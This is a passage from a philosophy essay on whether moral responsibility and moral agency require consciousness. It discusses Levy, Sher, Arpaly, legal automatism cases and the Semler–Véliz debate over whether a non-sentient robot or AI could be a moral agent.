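The mouse experiment shows that people can feel they intended a stop that someone else made, but it is not evidence about the stops they made themselves. Similarly, in some cities the button at a pedestrian crossing does nothing at busy times, because the lights run on a timer. Someone who presses it and sees the lights change will think they caused the change, just as they would if the button worked. Their mistake doesn't show that no button ever changes the lights.

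Wegner also collected cases of the opposite error, in which people cause something without feeling that they did. In facilitated communication, a helper steadies the hand of a person with a severe disability to help them type. Controlled tests showed that the helpers were producing the messages, often while believing that they were not. These cases show that people can act without feeling that they willed the action, but not that the same process produces a letter someone has planned, drafted and corrected.

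Even if the feeling of willing is always an inference, it may usually be correct. People use similar clues to infer that a stone broke a window, since the stone hit the glass just before the glass broke and nothing else was near. To show that conscious intentions do not affect behaviour, researchers would need to change only those intentions and find that behaviour stayed the same. The if-then experiments come closer to this test than the mouse experiment does, because they change people's plans and measure what they do, and the behaviour does change.

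## Does moral agency need consciousness?

Many people assume that it is fair to praise or blame someone for an act only if they did it consciously. If the motor command for an act goes out before the person is aware of intending it, blaming them might seem unfair.

Semler's *Moral Agency without Consciousness* (2025) distinguishes two claims that are easy to confuse. The first is that only a conscious being can be a moral agent, roughly something that can act for moral reasons and be morally responsible for what it does. The second is that a moral agent is responsible for a particular act only if it is conscious of certain things at the time. A sleeping woman is still a moral agent because she keeps the capacities she uses when awake, but nobody would blame her for knocking over a lamp in her sleep.

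Late awareness matters only to the second claim. The woman at the desk is conscious the whole time. She may be unaware of one intention for a fraction of a second, but that is no reason to doubt that she can tell right from wrong.

### What a person has to be aware of

Suppose the key now sends an email accusing a colleague of theft. The woman spent the morning writing it, and she knows he stole nothing. She rests her finger on the key for a while, then presses it. The motor command goes out 50 ms before she is aware of intending to press now.

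On Neil Levy's account, those 50 ms make no difference to whether she is to blame. His "consciousness thesis", defended in *Consciousness and Moral Responsibility* (2014), is that people are morally responsible for an act only if they are conscious of the facts that give it its moral significance. Here those facts are that the accusation is false and will harm the colleague, and she has known both all morning. Suppose instead that somebody had secretly connected the key to the email, and she thought she was taking part in a timing experiment. She would not be responsible for the accusation, even if her awareness of the intention to press had come a full second before the motor command.

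According to Caruso's (2015) *Précis of Neil Levy's Consciousness and Moral Responsibility*, Levy considers Libet's and Wegner's work irrelevant to moral responsibility. He doubts that their findings show what people take them to show, but even if they did, they would concern only whether consciousness starts actions. He cares about whether people's conscious weighing of reasons affects what they do. *Consciousness, Free Will, and Moral Responsibility* (Caruso, 2018) similarly distinguishes views that require conscious initiation from views that require awareness of an action's morally important features.

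Levy's thesis requires people to be conscious only of the facts that make an act good or bad, as they understand them. If they had to be conscious of every mental state that shapes their behaviour, Levy says, nobody would be responsible for anything. So a man who puts money in a famine-relief box deserves credit for his generosity even if the collector is a fraud.

Levy means something close to access consciousness, not phenomenal consciousness. He requires the facts to be "personally available", which has two parts. The person must be able to recall them easily, given a wide range of ordinary cues and without a leading question. The facts must also be "online", meaning that they are shaping what the person thinks or does.

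Levy bases the consciousness requirement for moral responsibility on global workspace theory, which holds that conscious information reaches many otherwise separate systems in the brain, while unconscious information is less widely available. If so, people can check only conscious information against everything they believe and value. Levy applies this to the two leading accounts of responsibility. On one, people are responsible for acts that express who they are and what they value, and an act can't express someone's values if they had no chance to compare the two. On the other, people are responsible for acts they control, which means that whatever produces the act must regularly recognise reasons to do otherwise. Levy argues that people can't respond to such reasons if they are unaware of them.

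Levy's argument depends on the claim that unconscious information stays out of a person's wider reasoning. Bayne's argument that volitions must be conscious relies on a similar premise, but Levy's is easier to defend because he requires only that the information be available, not that it be felt.

In an experiment by Eric Uhlmann and Geoffrey Cohen, participants assessed a man and a woman for the job of police chief. One was streetwise but had little formal education, and the other was well educated but not streetwise. Participants rated whichever quality the man had as more important for the job, and rated him better qualified. Levy thinks the participants were not directly responsible for the sexism of this choice, because they were conscious of the qualification they cited but not of the preference for a man that led them to cite it.

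This seems lenient, but it leaves room for indirect responsibility. In a further experiment, the bias disappeared when participants committed to criteria before learning the applicants' sex. An employer who knows this and doesn't bother to set criteria first has made a conscious choice for which we can blame them.

Levy is less willing to excuse people who do not notice an influence on their behavior but are aware of what they are doing. John Darley and Daniel Batson sent Princeton seminary students across campus to give a talk, past a man slumped in a doorway, coughing and moaning. Of those told to hurry, 10% stopped to help, compared with 63% of those under no time pressure. Levy thinks the hurried students could still be responsible because they knew they were walking past someone in distress, even if they did not know how much the hurry had affected them. But Darley and Batson suspected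 that some of them never realized the man might need help, and Levy's thesis would excuse those students.

Meeting the consciousness condition is not enough to make someone responsible. Levy thinks nobody ever deserves blame, because luck plays too large a part in what people do, but he expects the consciousness thesis to persuade more people than his view about blame.

### A child left in a car

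Bayne's example of Pete, who was preoccupied with work and left his sleeping son Oscar in a hot car, is a hard case for Levy. Real cases are often similar, with a parent who has departed from the usual routine and is hurrying to work.

Pete was not conscious of the fact that made walking away so terrible. It is less obvious that this fact was personally unavailable to him. If a colleague had asked how Oscar was, Pete would probably have remembered at once. But his knowledge was not online, since it had no effect on what he did, so he was not directly responsible for leaving Oscar. On Levy's account, the excuse depends on the second part of the definition, which requires information to be online.

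Many people would hesitate to excuse Pete so easily. *Moral Responsibility for Unwitting Omissions* points out that we ordinarily blame many people who forget things, such as a dog in a hot car, although they seem to lack awareness and control. One solution is to trace the blame back to an earlier choice. If Pete's wife had suggested that morning that he put his work bag on the back seat next to Oscar, and he had decided it wasn't worth the trouble, we could blame him for that decision. But he may never have made such a choice, and if the earlier lapse was also unwitting, we would need to find a still earlier one. This is one reason the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Epistemic Condition for Moral Responsibility* treats the knowledge requirement for responsibility as a source of scepticism about whether anyone is responsible.

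In *Who Knew?* (2009), George Sher rejects the assumption behind the problem, that people's responsibility extends only as far as their awareness of what they are doing. He calls this the searchlight view. He thinks it appeals to us because we take the perspective of someone deciding what to do, who can use only what they are aware of. People judging the act afterwards can also consider what that person was unaware of.

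One of his cases is Joliet, who hears noises downstairs, panics and shoots her own son, thinking he is a burglar. On Sher's account, someone who did not realise that an act was wrong is still responsible for its wrongness if

- they had evidence that it was wrong;
- their failure to recognise this fell below a standard that applied to them;
- the failure came from the attitudes, dispositions and traits that make them the person they are.

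The last condition is included because "she should have known" only adds a second standard that Joliet unknowingly broke, whereas her tendency to panic connects the mistake to *her*.

Pete meets the first two conditions. He had put Oscar in the car, was capable of remembering this, and had to remember it to keep his son safe. The third is harder to judge. If he habitually neglects his family for his work, the lapse came from who he is. But it may have come from the ordinary workings of memory and habit, which took him through his usual morning on the one day he had to do something different. Sher identifies a person with the states that together sustain their characteristic patterns of conscious and rational activity. Memory and habit are surely among these, so Sher would probably hold Pete responsible. But almost any lapse would then meet the third condition, because everybody's thinking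 depends on memory and habit.

A reviewer of *Who Knew?* suspects that Sher's cases draw on several meanings of "responsible". When we ask whether Pete is responsible, we might be asking whether he or his wife left Oscar in the car, what we should now think of him as a father, or whether he should go to prison. Pete clearly left Oscar in the car, but that does not settle the other two questions. Levy's thesis is about whether people deserve blame, so he can agree with Sher that Pete is responsible in some other sense.

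Nomy Arpaly also denies that responsibility always requires awareness, but for a different reason. According to *Discussion of Nomy Arpaly's Unprincipled Virtue* (2007), Arpaly holds that people deserve praise when they respond to the features that in fact make an action right. Her example is Mark Twain's Huckleberry Finn, who believes he ought to hand over Jim, an escaped slave, but doesn't. If Huck is responding to what makes helping Jim right, he deserves praise, even though he thinks he is doing wrong. Levy could accept this, because Huck is conscious of Jim as a friend and of what would happen to Jim if he were handed over. Huck is unaware only that these facts make helping Jim right.

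In *Unprincipled Virtue* (2003), Arpaly argues that whether ignorance excuses someone depends on the quality of their will. A man who forgets his partner's birthday because he hardly ever thinks about her shows how little he cares. If Pete adores Oscar, his forgetting doesn't show a lack of care, and Arpaly's test would probably excuse him, as Levy's does. Her test also explains the mixed reaction to such cases better than the other two, because people tend to want to know what sort of father Pete was before they judge him.

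### What criminal courts ask

Criminal offences usually require a voluntary act as well as a guilty state of mind. A defendant who pleads automatism claims that there was no voluntary act.

In May 1987, Kenneth Parks, a Canadian, drove 23 kilometres to his parents-in-law's home, choked his father-in-law unconscious, and stabbed his mother-in-law to death. He argued in his defence that he had been sleepwalking. Parks and many of his relatives had a history of sleepwalking, and two sleep studies found abnormalities. The jury acquitted him, and the Supreme Court of Canada upheld the verdict.

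The legal outcome depends on the cause of an automatism as well as the lack of control. If the law classes the cause as a disease of the mind, the defendant usually receives a special verdict, which may lead to detention or treatment, instead of a simple acquittal. Courts disagree about whether sleepwalking counts as a disease of the mind. In 1991, the English Court of Appeal treated a case of violent sleepwalking as insanity.

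Lack of awareness is not enough for the defence of automatism. In 1993, the same court considered a lorry driver who had drifted along the hard shoulder of a motorway and killed two people. An expert said that the monotony of the road had put him in a state called "driving without awareness". The court held that this was not automatism, because the driver had kept some control of the lorry and the defence requires a total loss of voluntary control.

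People can also be liable for harm they were not aware of causing. Greenberg writes in *What Does It Say About Me?* that negligence is a ground for civil liability and, to a more limited extent, for criminal liability, though it often has to be "gross", or very serious. A court trying Pete for negligence would therefore ask how far he fell below what a parent should do, and could convict him even though he had forgotten Oscar was there. None of these tests requires a court to establish whether a defendant became aware of an intention before the motor command.

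On Levy's general account, Parks was not responsible because he was not conscious that he was stabbing an innocent person or that she was begging him to stop, so these facts could not interact with his beliefs and values. Levy thinks Parks was following "action scripts", chains of well-practised movements in which each step triggers the next. Such scripts respond to some cues, such as the layout of the streets, but cannot adjust to anything outside what the person has learned.

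The idea works better for driving than for another of Levy's examples. A woman who had taken the sleeping drug zolpidem got out of bed and sent three emails in six minutes, inviting friends to dinner and drinks the next day. She later remembered none of it. Typing is a well-practised skill, but she also had to compose the messages, which seems to require more flexibility than a script allows. Perhaps invitations are formulaic enough for a script to cover them, or perhaps she was partly aware of what she was writing and then forgot it.

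### Could something that feels nothing be a moral agent?

Pete and Parks are conscious beings who were temporarily unaware of something. Whether something with no experience at all could be a moral agent is a separate question.

| | What is missing | For how long |
|---|---|---|
| The woman at the desk | Awareness of intending to press now | A fraction of a second |
| Pete | Awareness that Oscar is in the car | Hours |
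| Parks | Awareness of what he is doing, and to whom | The whole attack |
| A robot without consciousness | Any experience | Always |

Even on the most alarming interpretation, Libet's results put everyone in the first row and give no reason to think that people are like the robot.

Semler asks us to imagine helping computer scientists build a robot that is a moral agent, without being able to make it phenomenally conscious. She assumes it can have access consciousness, which she considers necessary for moral agency, so she and Levy do not disagree. She argues that the robot could still have the four capacities that moral agency most plausibly requires.

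The first is action. Semler argues that the beliefs, desires and intentions behind an action need not feel like anything. Kaitlyn relies on her belief that Switzerland is a country when she packs her passport, but the belief doesn't feel like anything. Thea's desire for a marker to write on a whiteboard can also lack any feeling. This is convincing for beliefs and long-term intentions, but less so for the state that starts a movement. Semler says that intending to raise one's arm doesn't feel like anything. Bayne would deny this, and a single example doesn't settle the dispute.

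Moral agents also need moral concepts, such as wrongness and pain. For Semler, having a concept means being able to use it accurately and in sophisticated ways. For example, someone who can think that dogs are cute and cats are scary should also be able to think that cats are cute and dogs are scary. Raffaele Rodogno objects that nobody can fully grasp "morally wrong" without moral emotions, just as a blind person with a device that detects colours would miss part of what "red" means. Semler replies that the blind person still has the concept of red, and can learn that blue calms people and why. Similarly, a robot could know that people in pain want the pain to stop, how pain affects them and that causing it is usually wrong. This would be enough for the robot to work out its obligations, even though it would not know what pain feels like.

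The third capacity, responding to moral reasons, involves noticing the facts that matter, treating them as reasons for or against an action, and being able to change course accordingly. Suppose Aleks can take a quick route home that would injure a bystander or a slower one that wouldn't. He needs to notice the bystander, count the injury against the quick route, and take the slower one. People often notice such facts through feeling, but a description of the situation can supply the same information.

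The last is moral understanding, which goes beyond following a list of rules. Semler borrows a test from the philosopher Alison Hills, on which people who understand why an act is wrong can follow an explanation, give one in their own words, and apply it to similar cases. These are abilities to reason, and Semler sees nothing in them that requires feeling. She adds that people regularly understand the moral importance of experiences they haven't had, as when someone who has never been a refugee understands why it matters that another person is one.

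Semler acknowledges that all the people in these examples have felt *something*. A critic could say that people need some experience of suffering, from which they extend their understanding to other cases. Semler answers that such extensions often fail. Mel does not learn what depression is like from ordinary sadness, and depressed people might object if Mel claimed otherwise. So it is unclear why having felt one bad thing should make the decisive difference to understanding all the others. The critic has to explain this, but Semler's reply does not show that a being with no experience could understand morality. She admits that this part of her argument is partly speculative, because no such being exists.

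### Does a moral reason have to be felt?

Véliz (2021), in *Moral zombies*, argues that moral agency requires sentience, the capacity to feel pleasure and pain, and tries to explain why. In philosophy, a zombie is an imaginary creature that is physically identical to a human being and behaves in the same way but has no experience. A moral zombie would give to charity and apologise for its mistakes but feel no compassion or guilt. Véliz argues that it could not be a moral agent because it is not sentient.

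Véliz's argument begins with autonomy. She takes eight meanings of the word from Arpaly and keeps two, governing oneself and responding to reasons. She discards acting without help, for example, because tornadoes do that. In one of her examples, a woman asks a zombie to stop standing on her foot because it hurts. The zombie moves, but Véliz doubts that it is responding to the woman's reason, because it has never felt pain. Similarly, in her view, a robot that offers to carry someone's heavy shopping is following an instruction. It doesn't know what aching arms feel like, and it doesn't care. In place of values, it would have "items on a list", ranked by number.

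The example of the foot does not show this. We could change the facts to find out which one the zombie was responding to. Suppose it stays put if the woman says she is joking, moves more quickly if she cries out, and avoids other people's feet from then on. It would be responding to her pain in every way we can test. Véliz has to say that something is still missing, and the best candidate is caring.

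Following Hume, she holds that beliefs alone never move anyone to act morally, and that moral action also takes feelings. Semler agrees that beliefs need help from desires, but thinks a desire is whatever works with beliefs to produce action. On that definition, a robot could want other people to be well off, and it might have fewer selfish desires than we do because it would get no pleasure from satisfying them. So the two disagree about whether a desire has to be felt. Semler's view is stronger, since people often act on desires that involve no noticeable feeling, though her examples are mostly of small, practical desires rather than deep concern for someone.

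Psychopaths seem to support Véliz's view, because they can be highly intelligent and can talk about morality while having little compassion or guilt. She concludes that intelligence is not enough for moral agency. Semler replies that psychopaths may be moral agents who behave badly, or may fail to be moral agents because they govern themselves poorly in other ways. Psychopaths do feel pleasure and pain, so they cannot show how a complete lack of feeling would affect moral agency.

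Véliz's argument is stronger on punishment. Locking up a robot that feels nothing would be only for show, because the robot would lose nothing it values. Semler accepts that some of our responses to wrongdoing would be out of place with such a robot. She also expects people whose theories of responsibility centre on emotions to reject her account. A robot could therefore have moral obligations, and act wrongly by breaking them, even if there were little point in resenting or punishing it.

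### Bacteria, companies and computer programs

Some accounts of agency require much less than any of this. On these views, a bacterium is an agent because it acts on its surroundings in ways that help it survive, such as by swimming towards sugar. So is a simple program that learns by trial and error to repeat whatever earns it a reward. Semler accepts that moral agents probably need at least this kind of agency, but neither the bacterium nor the program has moral concepts.

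Luciano Floridi and J. W. Sanders go further and allow moral agency without any mental states, which they call "mind-less morality". They say an artificial agent can be morally *accountable* for a harm because it is the source of the harm, without being *responsible* for it. Véliz objects that calling something a moral agent means that we can hold it responsible. Véliz's use of the term is better, since otherwise calling something a moral agent would add little to saying that it caused the harm.

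Companies are a more serious case. Several philosophers, including Christian List and Philip Pettit, hold that a company can be a moral agent although it has no experiences of its own. If a mining company's engineers report that a dam is unsafe and its board votes to postpone the repairs, we blame the company as well as the directors. The company has a decision procedure that can take account of moral reasons. But as Semler notes, someone who thinks moral agency requires consciousness can reply that companies are made up of conscious people. A company run entirely by software would be a better test.

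As far as anyone knows, no AI system is conscious. Véliz wrote in 2021 that people can reprogram an algorithm but cannot persuade it by giving it reasons, though much of her discussion concerned programs that play chess, filter spam or pick out customers. Language models now often change their answers or plans when a user gives them a reason, and they refuse some requests on moral grounds. They may not be responding to reasons in the full sense, but the case against their moral agency can no longer rest on the claim that they cannot be persuaded.

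Formosa, Hipólito and Montefiore (2025) also deny that current AI systems are genuine agents, but for reasons other than lack of feeling. They say that these systems work within rigid, pre-programmed objectives and cannot reflect critically on themselves, though they do not rule out that future systems could. The claim about rigid objectives fits a chess program better than a language model that works out its own steps towards a goal described in ordinary words. The claim about self-reflection is harder to dismiss, because a model can produce a criticism of its own goals without being able to change them.

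Véliz worries that if we treat algorithms as moral agents, the people who design and use them will escape blame. That would be a good reason to be careful about what we call a moral agent, but it isn't evidence about which things are moral agents. One agent's responsibility also doesn't have to reduce another's. A manager who orders an accountant to falsify the books is no less to blame because the accountant is a moral agent too.
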